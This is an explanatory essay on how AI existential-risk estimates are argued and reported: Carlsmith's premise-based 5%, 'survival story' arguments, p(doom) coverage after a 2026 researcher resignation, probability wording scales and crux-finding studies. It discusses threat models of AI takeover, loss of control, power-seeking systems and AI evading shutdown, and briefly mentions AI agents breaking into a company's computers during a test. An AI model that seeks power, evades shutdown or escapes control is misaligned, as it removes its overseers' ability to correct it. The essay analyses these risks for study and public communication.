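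Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He warns in his report that people may not adjust enough for earlier premises and that adding premises tends to lower the final probability, but also that a short list can hide how many things have to go wrong. He gives Soares the example of someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. That prediction requires several unlikely events, and a forecaster should separate them. If a hidden factor would make several steps more likely, Carlsmith thinks the author should make it a premise. He also doubts that the steps in his own argument are as closely linked as Soares suggests, because the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

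Carlsmith tested his result by cutting the argument from six premises to three, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these again came to about 5%. If the number of premises had been determining the answer, halving it should have raised the result considerably. Carlsmith admits that this is weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Soares's estimate did change with the number of premises. He got 77% with three and 69% with six, and took the difference as a sign that he had made the mistake himself.

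The multiplication is correct, so calling the argument a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't refute it. A critic has to say which probability is too low, or name another way for the outcome to happen. Soares did both, and his specific doubts about premises 3 and 5 are more informative than his general complaint about long lists. That complaint is a good reason to distrust a list in which every number is close to 50%.

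### Listing the ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. Their basic argument has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then list four ways in which one of these could turn out to be false:

1. Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so nobody can build such systems.
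2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
3. Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity survives if any one of these four routes works. The paper compares this to tossing up to four coins, which may be weighted, one at a time. Humanity is safe as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails. A reader can estimate the risk of destruction by multiplying together each route's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

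If each of the four routes to survival has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a strong optimist who gives each route 90% and so puts the chance of destruction at one in ten thousand. The pessimist who gives each route 10% thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that ratio to survival, but the two chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

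They think the optimist's numbers are unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. If you are 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will keep dangerous systems from ever existing, you have to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work if such systems appear to keep the total risk below 5%.

The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, but readers have to judge a different kind of claim. In his version, catastrophe requires six premises to be true, while in the survival-story version it requires four routes to survival to fail. A cautious reader who gives only 10% to any specific claim about the distant future would put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million after reading Carlsmith's premises, but at 66% after reading the four survival stories. The same caution favours whichever outcome the author didn't break into claims.

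A consistent reader would get the same answer whether the premises describe how catastrophe happens or how it is avoided. In an appendix, Carlsmith rewrote his premises as six ways of avoiding catastrophe and got a 95% chance of avoiding it, which matches his original 5% chance of catastrophe. But he deliberately made the two sets of numbers agree, and people who see only one version have no reason to check that theirs do.

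Soares objects that even in the rewritten version, just one thing has to go right for humanity to survive. He offers a different list, in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival 22.5% likely. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

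This dispute is about an unnumbered premise. Soares's example assumes that survival needs all three conditions. *AI Survival Stories* assumes that humanity has only four routes to safety, and Carlsmith's calculation assumes that catastrophe comes through his six steps. Choosing a layout means making a claim about the world, which an author can add to the list. Cappelen and colleagues suggest a category for "other survival stories" but leave it out of their calculations. A fifth route with a 20% chance of working would reduce the pessimist's 66% to about 52%.

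They acknowledge that their layout also makes sceptics explain how humanity will survive. A sympathetic reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes this as first assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might save it. People who already think the danger is real will find that natural. Others may reasonably ask why destruction should be the starting point, since a chemist who warns about a new compound usually has to show that it is poisonous.

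The results also depend on the period considered. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, but Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over a few thousand years, which makes oversight look much less promising. A risk of one in a thousand each year comes to about 5% between 2021 and 2070, and to 95% over 3,000 years. When a critic defended the alignment story, Cappelen and colleagues answered partly by pointing to this long period. They also count people as having survived if AI systems hold political power but leave them considerable personal freedom, an outcome Carlsmith could count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith's 5% and the 6.25% from Cappelen and colleagues therefore measure different things.

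### Ten arguments for general readers

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) presents numbered premises to people who would not read a report like Carlsmith's. Each argument has a name, and most have two to four premises, a few objections, and the names of people who have discussed the argument favourably. AI Impacts also polled readers on the arguments.

Several of the arguments don't involve a machine turning against its makers. One is that AI could help people invent other dangerous technologies faster and give more people access to them. Another is that events could move too quickly for people to make real choices. A third is that AI could give some people enough power to create a future that others would find appalling. The list also includes a comparison with human dominance over other animals and an appeal to expert opinion.

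The argument that AI Impacts calls "loss of control via inferiority" goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably leave most decisions to them.
3. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
4. A future that people don't control will probably be bad for them.

AI Impacts objects that people already use software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and that this software makes many "decisions" for them without taking away their power. It also argues that people avoid being overpowered by companies, which are more capable than any individual, and could similarly keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for customers.

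AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the wiki version by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, adds pictures and comparisons. It illustrates this argument with the coronation of Henry VI, who became king of England as a baby. A child king may have all the official power and still be unable to protect his interests, because his advisers understand so much more than he does. The comparison is easy to grasp, and since the premises are right below it, readers can see what it is supposed to support.

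The format makes gaps easy to find. The four premises don't end in a stated conclusion, so readers have to infer that the argument concludes the future will probably be bad. AI Impacts doesn't say which premise each objection attacks, although both seem aimed mainly at the third. It is unclear what counts as "most decisions" in the second premise, since a spam filter makes far more decisions than a parliament but has much less power. The fourth premise also depends on an unlisted claim about what is good for people.

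AI Impacts gives no probabilities for the premises, and readers shouldn't simply assign one to each argument and combine them. Someone who gave each of the ten arguments a 5% chance of describing a real catastrophe, and treated them as independent, would put the total risk at 40%. But AI Impacts warns that the arguments often describe the same scenario or use the same evidence, so the total could be much closer to 5%.

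The attributions are also less certain than they look. The wiki describes the people named as probably endorsing the arguments, and according to a footnote, Young sees an 80% chance that each person would have endorsed the argument in question.

Numbered premises can be just as useful for testing sceptical arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates three that appear often in the popular media, partly because academics have given them little attention. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. This argument needs the premises that public attention is limited, that warnings about extinction draw it away from present harms, and that those harms deserve it more. The second premise is factual, and researchers can test it. The third is partly a value premise, and it also depends on how likely extinction is. If all three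 are true, they show that people should talk less about the risk of extinction, but not that the risk is small.

### Vague words and missing routes

Numbered premises can still be imprecise. Carlsmith doesn't think his are clear enough for a prediction market, and he warns that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. For example, Soares finds Carlsmith's definition of an APS system awkward, so he substitutes his own idea of the systems worth worrying about. He concedes that this may account for some of their apparent disagreement. The two columns in the table therefore contain their answers to slightly different questions.

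Readers can also misunderstand ordinary words. Most people would take "strong incentives to build APS systems" to mean that customers want AI with those properties. Carlsmith uses the phrase more broadly. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer a fireproof one. Someone who misses this could reject premise 2 on the grounds that nobody wants an AI that understands how to gain power.

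Making a premise more precise can exclude relevant cases. The trillion-dollar figure makes premise 4 much easier to check than "serious damage" would, but it would exclude an AI that did little visible harm before taking over. The words "much harder" in premise 3 are vague, but if Carlsmith had written "at least twice as expensive", he would have excluded cases where safety costs only slightly more and companies still skip it.

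There is also no single correct way to divide an argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same ground as Carlsmith with a different list of premises, including a separate claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training. A reader who doubts that claim can reject it directly, but would find no obvious premise to reject in Carlsmith's list.

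A list of premises may also leave out a route to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive AI takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economies and political institutions until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, so a reader could reject premise 3 of Carlsmith's argument and still worry about it. Carlsmith also excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. His 5% is therefore an estimate for one kind of catastrophe. A newspaper that reported it as the chance of AI destroying humanity's future would leave out other possibilities, such as a dictator using obedient AI to stay in power for ever.

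## Stating how likely and how uncertain

Carlsmith used a whole report to explain what his 5% refers to, but most people who give a p(doom) do so in a sentence. Readers can't tell from the number alone which event the person means, by what date, what they assume people will do to prevent it, or what the estimate is based on.

### One set of beliefs, five percentages

Suppose a researcher called Maya tells a journalist that her p(doom) is 10%. She means the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. She thinks governments are 60% likely to impose strict controls on AI, and she puts the risk at 2% if they do and 22% if they don't. Her 10% is the weighted average, 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 22%. In half of the catastrophes she imagines, people survive under rulers they can never remove. She expects four-fifths of the extinction risk to come after 2036, because the systems that worry her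 don't exist yet.

| Question | Maya's answer |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 10% |
| The same, if governments impose strict controls | 2% |
| The same, if they don't | 22% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 5% |
| Human extinction from AI by the end of 2036 | 1% |

One newspaper could accurately quote her as saying 22% and another as saying 1%, and their readers would think two experts disagreed. None of the five numbers shows whether she spent a month building a model or picked a round figure that her colleagues also use. She could clear up most of this by saying, "I think there's about a 5% chance that AI drives humans extinct by 2100, allowing for the controls I expect governments to adopt. That's my own judgement, and I didn't use a model to produce it."

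Published estimates also vary widely with the event and date in question. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which superforecasters and other experts gave a 2.1% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population, and 0.38% to extinction by the end of the century, more than a fivefold difference. The date can matter just as much. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

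The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks such numbers vary because "we are clueless". She also mentions nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. The 2.1% estimate is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. The nine forecasters' longer period should raise their estimate, but the much higher death toll should lower it. Only strange beliefs about the twenty-second century could explain the whole gap, so some of the disagreement is real.

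The assumption about human response is the easiest to miss. A reader commenting on the article by Hanania points out that some optimistic forecasters have probably allowed for governments banning or restricting the technology. Anyone who cites their low estimates as a reason not to regulate is arguing against something that helped make those estimates low. A minister who heard Maya's 10%, thought it tolerable and dropped the plan for controls would be accepting a 22% risk.

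### What Jacob Coxon said

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sound measured in the press had expressed fear to him in private. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his posts at length.

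His sentence names an event and a date but gives no probability. "Could" is true whether the chance is 1% or 60%. The sentence is also a claim about what other people believe, based on what he heard at work. A confidential survey of his colleagues in 2026 might have shown that he was wrong about their opinions, but everyone still being alive in 2031 won't. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) carefully separates the researcher's claims from ones he didn't make. For example, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure they are under, not fake.

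Hubinger gave the number a day later, in a post agreeing with him: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a follow-up, Hubinger said that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* also quotes Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, who wrote that developers believe AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" and that this could happen in the next few years. The three men broadly agreed, but they named two different events and three different periods.

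Coxon gave further dates in interviews. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". International Business Times describes this as tightening the clock, but the statements don't give a date for extinction. People could lose control of AI years before it killed anyone, and "crunch time" is when his colleagues expected the companies to decide humanity's fate. Merging the statements would wrongly suggest that Coxon predicted extinction by the end of 2027. He told CNN that the models that existed then posed no risk of extinction because they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level.

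### How "could" and the date fared

Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its opening sentence but "within the decade" in the line under the headline, which many people would take to mean by 2030. The Irish Times combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, telling readers there was a more than 10% chance of everyone being dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030. It credited the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, a label Coxon rejects because he revealed no company secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

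Even *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which criticizes these numbers, makes the same slip. It quotes Hubinger's post correctly, but a few lines later describes his estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

The change of date makes the warning much more alarming. Suppose the risk is the same every year and adds up to 10% over ten years. By the end of 2030 it would have reached about 4%. To reach 10% by then, the yearly risk would have to be more than twice as high. Since Hubinger is worried about systems that nobody has built yet, he might well put the risk by the end of 2030 below 4%.

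News reports also changed the number. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, drops "more than", and the summary adds that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post. A CNN report carried in Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* gives his estimate as *under* 10%, probably because somebody misread the ">" sign. Writing "more than" in words would have prevented that.

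Most headlines kept the word "could", but it wasn't always useful. CBS News put it after a percentage in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Taken literally, this is the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the chance that it does. If AI had a 10% chance of gaining that ability and a 50% chance of then using it, the risk of extinction would be 5%. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that AI kills everyone. A writer who gives a percentage should follow it with "will", because the percentage already expresses the doubt.

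Other coverage left out the uncertainty. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* says scientists are warning that AI *will* wipe out the human race within a decade. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* asks in its headline why companies can't act "despite knowing" that AI could kill everyone, which presents a belief as knowledge. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) says AI developers have "already calculated the odds", although Hubinger described no calculation. Some outlets conveyed the uncertainty in the same amount of space. For example, Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* tells readers that the figure is Hubinger's personal view and that Anthropic has not officially adopted it.

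In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, written for journal editors, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) explains why a predicted date for extinction needs its own evidence. Someone might have good reason to expect dangerous capabilities by 2030. To predict extinction by 2030, they would also need to argue that somebody will deploy those capabilities, that the safeguards will fail and that the result will be death on a global scale, all before the deadline. He asks editors to keep qualifying words in headlines and to say whether a probability is a personal judgement or the output of a specified model.

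### The case against percentages

Most of the criticism in September was about the percentage. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), a software engineer, argues in the blog post *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when journalists hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume an established science supports the number. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could work from earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold wants researchers to keep warning people and to explain how things could go wrong, but to leave out the number.

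The fullest version of this argument is an older essay, from 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor republished it as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new preface, because they thought p(doom) was influencing policy more than ever. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the answer by a fifth. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents, but none of these shows whether a company will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help either. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points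 out that this would probably give a very low figure, but the figure would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people fear.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could produce heat faster than the air would lose it, and found that it couldn't. They could do this without ever having seen such an explosion because they had equations they could trust. Nobody has such equations for how a superintelligence would behave or how governments would respond to it.

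Only personal judgement remains, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it can justify policy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could accept. If it bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, people who would have used those models lose out, and "some experts feel the risk is 10%" is a poor reason to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress, and both accept that forecasts of extinction may be useful to researchers or private companies. They want policymakers to know that no validated method produced these estimates, but they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they say they aren't trying to make AI safety advocates give up numbers.

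### The reply that words hide the same guess

Defenders of numbers answer that a person who leaves out the percentage still has a guess. Someone who calls extinction "a real possibility" and asks for a halt in AI development must think it probable enough to justify one, while someone who calls the fear "science fiction" and opposes a halt must think extinction improbable enough to ignore. If a halt would be justified only by a risk above 1%, a government that decides against it is acting as if the risk were no higher than that, whether or not any official has written down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts therefore apply to reassuring judgements as much as to alarming ones, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is too small to matter.

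Numbers also let people see where they disagree and check forecasts on questions that will be settled soon. Nobody can score an extinction forecast in time to use the result, but Harford says we can observe the smaller disasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which start at the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. A poor record on those is a reason to pay less attention to a forecaster's views on the larger ones. A good record earns some trust, though skill at predicting accidents that kill a thousand people may be weak evidence of skill at predicting what a machine that can outwit everyone would do.

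This is a good reply to the demand to leave out numbers, but it doesn't answer the point about justification. Writing down a guess makes it easier to criticise but not more accurate. It can also make the guess seem authoritative, because readers mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and medical statistics, which are based on data. *We're all going to die?*, an article by a political scientist, offers the reasonable compromise that a number is fine as long as everyone understands that it measures a person's confidence, unlike the odds of a lottery. The author of a short text can explain this in half a sentence.

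How exact the number needs to be depends on the decision. Another reader of Hanania's article remarks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to try to make the risk far smaller. If so, arguing over the exact figure is a waste of time, unless a policy's downsides are large enough that someone who estimates 2% would reject it and someone who estimates 17% would accept it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts that experts' judgement may be the best evidence available, but says policymakers can ask experts for things other than a probability.

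Talking Points Memo suggests talking about a different kind of event, such as a rogue AI system that takes over the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone out, which people can picture and engineers can assess. It also reports that Gary Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but finds his account of the companies plausible and disturbing. Big Technology calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" but still rejects the popular theory that the warnings are advertising. They would be very bad advertising, because talk of extinction invites hearings and pauses just as both companies prepare to sell shares to the public. A sincere warning can include a worthless probability estimate, so these writers are right to judge the sincerity and the estimate separately.

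### What people hear in "likely"

Intelligence agencies have known for decades that replacing a number with a word causes misunderstandings. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, describes a 1951 report that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A senior State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had debated and approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed when they approved the sentence.

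Kent proposed fixed meanings. "Probable" would stand for about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" for about 93%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, later adopted a scale of the same kind:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
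| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On this scale, which doesn't include the word "could", a 12% chance of extinction is "unlikely". If that is roughly what Hubinger meant by "more than 10%", a newspaper could have correctly reported that a leading researcher thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone within ten years. Few readers would have guessed from this that he was issuing a warning.

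A scale helps only if readers use it, and David Budescu and colleagues found that they mostly don't. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), they gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Readers gave less extreme probabilities than the IPCC intended, typically taking "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable than the official range. Giving them the official table to consult didn't solve the problem. When the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", their interpretations agreed more with one another and with the official scale.

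Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). Across the samples, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers helped. If readers of AI texts behave the same way, a writer who calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 1% may leave them thinking of 20 or 30%. Adding two words, as in "very unlikely (about 1%)", would probably reduce the misreading.

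Some communicators worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read about facts such as the number of unemployed people. Some saw only an estimate, others also saw a numerical range, and others were told that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Readers apparently take a range as a sign that somebody has measured the uncertainty, while "might be higher or lower" leaves them to imagine how large it is.

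These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to write "between 1% and 10%", but the experiments concerned things that statisticians had already measured. A range for unemployment comes from a known sampling method, whereas a range for extinction comes from the same sort of judgement as the estimate itself. Readers might, perhaps rightly, put much less trust in a range like Carlsmith's, which runs from about 1% to about 40%.

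### Probability and confidence

A range around a probability makes sense even though the probability already expresses uncertainty about whether an event will happen, because the range reflects how good the evidence for that probability is.

Suppose two people each give a 50% chance that a drawing pin will land point up. Ana has tossed it 1,000 times and seen it land that way 500 times. Ben has never seen a drawing pin and considers every possible bias equally plausible. They should accept the same odds in a bet on the next toss. Then they watch ten more tosses, and eight land point up. Ben's estimate rises to 75%, while Ana's barely moves, to 50.3%, because she already had evidence from 1,000 tosses.

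The IPCC uses separate terms for confidence and likelihood. It rates confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. Its likelihood terms describe the probability of an outcome. "Low confidence" therefore doesn't mean "improbable", although it can sound that way in ordinary English.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in a risk assessment in August 2026, the month before Coxon resigned. According to International Business Times, the company called the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that automates research "low", but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The first statement is about probability and the second about evidence. This is consistent with Hubinger putting the chance of extinction above 10% over ten years, since he was talking about future systems. But someone who saw only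 "low risk" in one headline and "more than 10%" in another would probably think someone was lying.

Almost everyone who gives a p(doom) is in Ben's position, including people who give a very low one. They should expect to change their estimates a lot as evidence comes in, and a reader can fairly ask how much a given piece of news would change them. Low confidence is also a reason to favour policies that make sense whether the probability is 1% or 20%, and policies that a government can reverse.

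### The International AI Safety Report

Official assessments of AI have to describe this uncertainty on behalf of many experts. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than a hundred experts help to write, is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC climate assessment. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said that expert opinion varied greatly on how likely people were to lose control of AI within several years. Some experts considered it implausible, some likely, and some a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

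The 2026 edition came out in February, seven months before Coxon resigned. Davila Montenegro says it too reports both wide disagreement about the likelihood of losing control and important gaps in the evidence. It treats the timing and nature of the risk as uncertain, but notes that preparation may have to begin early. It defines the relevant capabilities by what systems do, which avoids arguing about whether a machine can want something.

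This wording is hard for headline writers to turn into a false deadline because it contains no date or percentage. It also separates the state of the evidence from the case for acting, so a reader can accept that nobody knows the probability and still see why a government might prepare. But "some experts" could mean three people or half the field. Readers who learn that some find loss of control implausible and others find it likely may imagine two equal camps with nobody in between. Reporting the spread of answers in a survey, with the exact question and the response rate, would correct that impression without claiming that the middle answer is right.

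## Showing the grounds for a belief and the points of disagreement

If readers learn only that some experts fear losing control of AI and others don't, they can't tell what each group's belief is based on or what would change it. A writer can explain which reasons each conclusion depends on and how good those reasons are, and can name the cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a person's view of the main claim.

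### Which reasons carry the weight

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project wrote a guide to what he calls reasoning transparency. He wants readers of an analysis to be able to answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" His main recommendations are that authors open with a summary linking each conclusion to the section that defends it, say which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

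Muehlhauser admits that his report on carbohydrates and obesity didn't make clear that randomised trials had influenced his conclusion more than anything else. A reader who found a mistake in other evidence might have thought she had refuted him, when the mistake would hardly have changed his mind.

The kinds of support he lists range from careful study of papers he feels qualified to judge, through quick skimming of papers he can barely judge, to vague impressions and plain intuition. Admitting to the weaker kinds takes few words. He introduces one claim about sleep research with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", and says some cost estimates come from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. In a report on consciousness, he tells readers that he held his four main assumptions before he started, so that they don't mistake these for findings. Many people who write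 about AI risk also start with their main assumptions already in place, and could tell their readers so.

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind that outreach texts often contain:

> Humanity could lose control of AI this century. AI agents have already broken into a company's computers, and leading researchers are alarmed. Nobody knows how to give an AI system the goals we want. Governments must act before it is too late.

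The same writer, following Muehlhauser's advice, might produce this:

> I think there's roughly a 10% chance that people permanently lose control of AI by 2100. That's a judgement, and I could easily talk myself into 3% or 25%. My estimate rests mostly on the argument that developers can't check what goals a system has picked up in training. I've read about a dozen papers on this and found the argument strong, though I couldn't follow the mathematics in some of them. The Hugging Face break-in changed my estimate only a little, because the agents were working on a test people had set them. I haven't looked into how fast hospitals, armies or power companies will adopt AI, and I'm assuming it will be fast. If researchers found a reliable way to read a system's goals, I'd lower my estimate to about 2%.

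The first version gives three reasons equal weight, and the break-in is the one most readers will remember. The second shows that the break-in hardly matters to the writer. It also shows a critic what to challenge, either the argument about training or the speed of adoption, which the writer hasn't studied. It leaves out the demand for government action, because that would need a further premise about what such action costs.

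The second version is three times as long, and a campaigner could fairly object that most people would stop reading by the fourth sentence. Muehlhauser accepts that transparency takes effort. He describes a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell that has 125 endnotes, and thinks most analysts shouldn't do that much work. Sometimes he makes a claim loosely in the text and precisely in a footnote. A leaflet or a video has no footnotes, but it has room for "I'd put this at about 10%, mainly because developers can't check what goals a system has learned, and that's my own judgement." Most of the other caveats can go on a linked page, but the writer can't fairly drop one that would change the reader's mind.

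Disclosing the grounds for a belief doesn't make weak grounds stronger. In one of Muehlhauser's examples, an author's view rests on many undocumented conversations, so the author doesn't expect to convince anyone. AI company staff who warn the public are often in that position. If they say so, readers at least know that they are being asked to trust a person rather than an argument they can check.

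### A search for cruxes

This kind of transparency shows what one side believes. To find out why two sides disagree, someone has to get them to work on the question together.

The Forecasting Research Institute first tried this in a tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk.

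In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of work by 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of this second group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

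The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. If people lived comfortably under AI rulers they couldn't remove, that wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast of catastrophe partly by moving some of the probability to "takeover".

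| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Persuasion explained little of even the small change in forecasts. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side put them. One concerned participant, called Yael in the study, summarised the sceptics' view as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and her own side's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". Each side thought the other's outcome needed many things to happen together, which is the same disagreement as over Carlsmith's premises and the survival stories. Still, some participants complained that the other group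 had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

### What a good crux would do, and what these did

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an excellent crux with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They differ only on how likely that transformation is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. In 2030 they will know whether it has happened, and almost all of their disagreement about extinction will disappear.

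The participants and organisers proposed about 250 real cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Most were meant to take about ten minutes to answer, and four about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely an event was and what probability they would give the main risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what probability each person should give the risk if the event didn't happen. The table shows group medians for some of the questions, all of which resolve by 2030.

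| Event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
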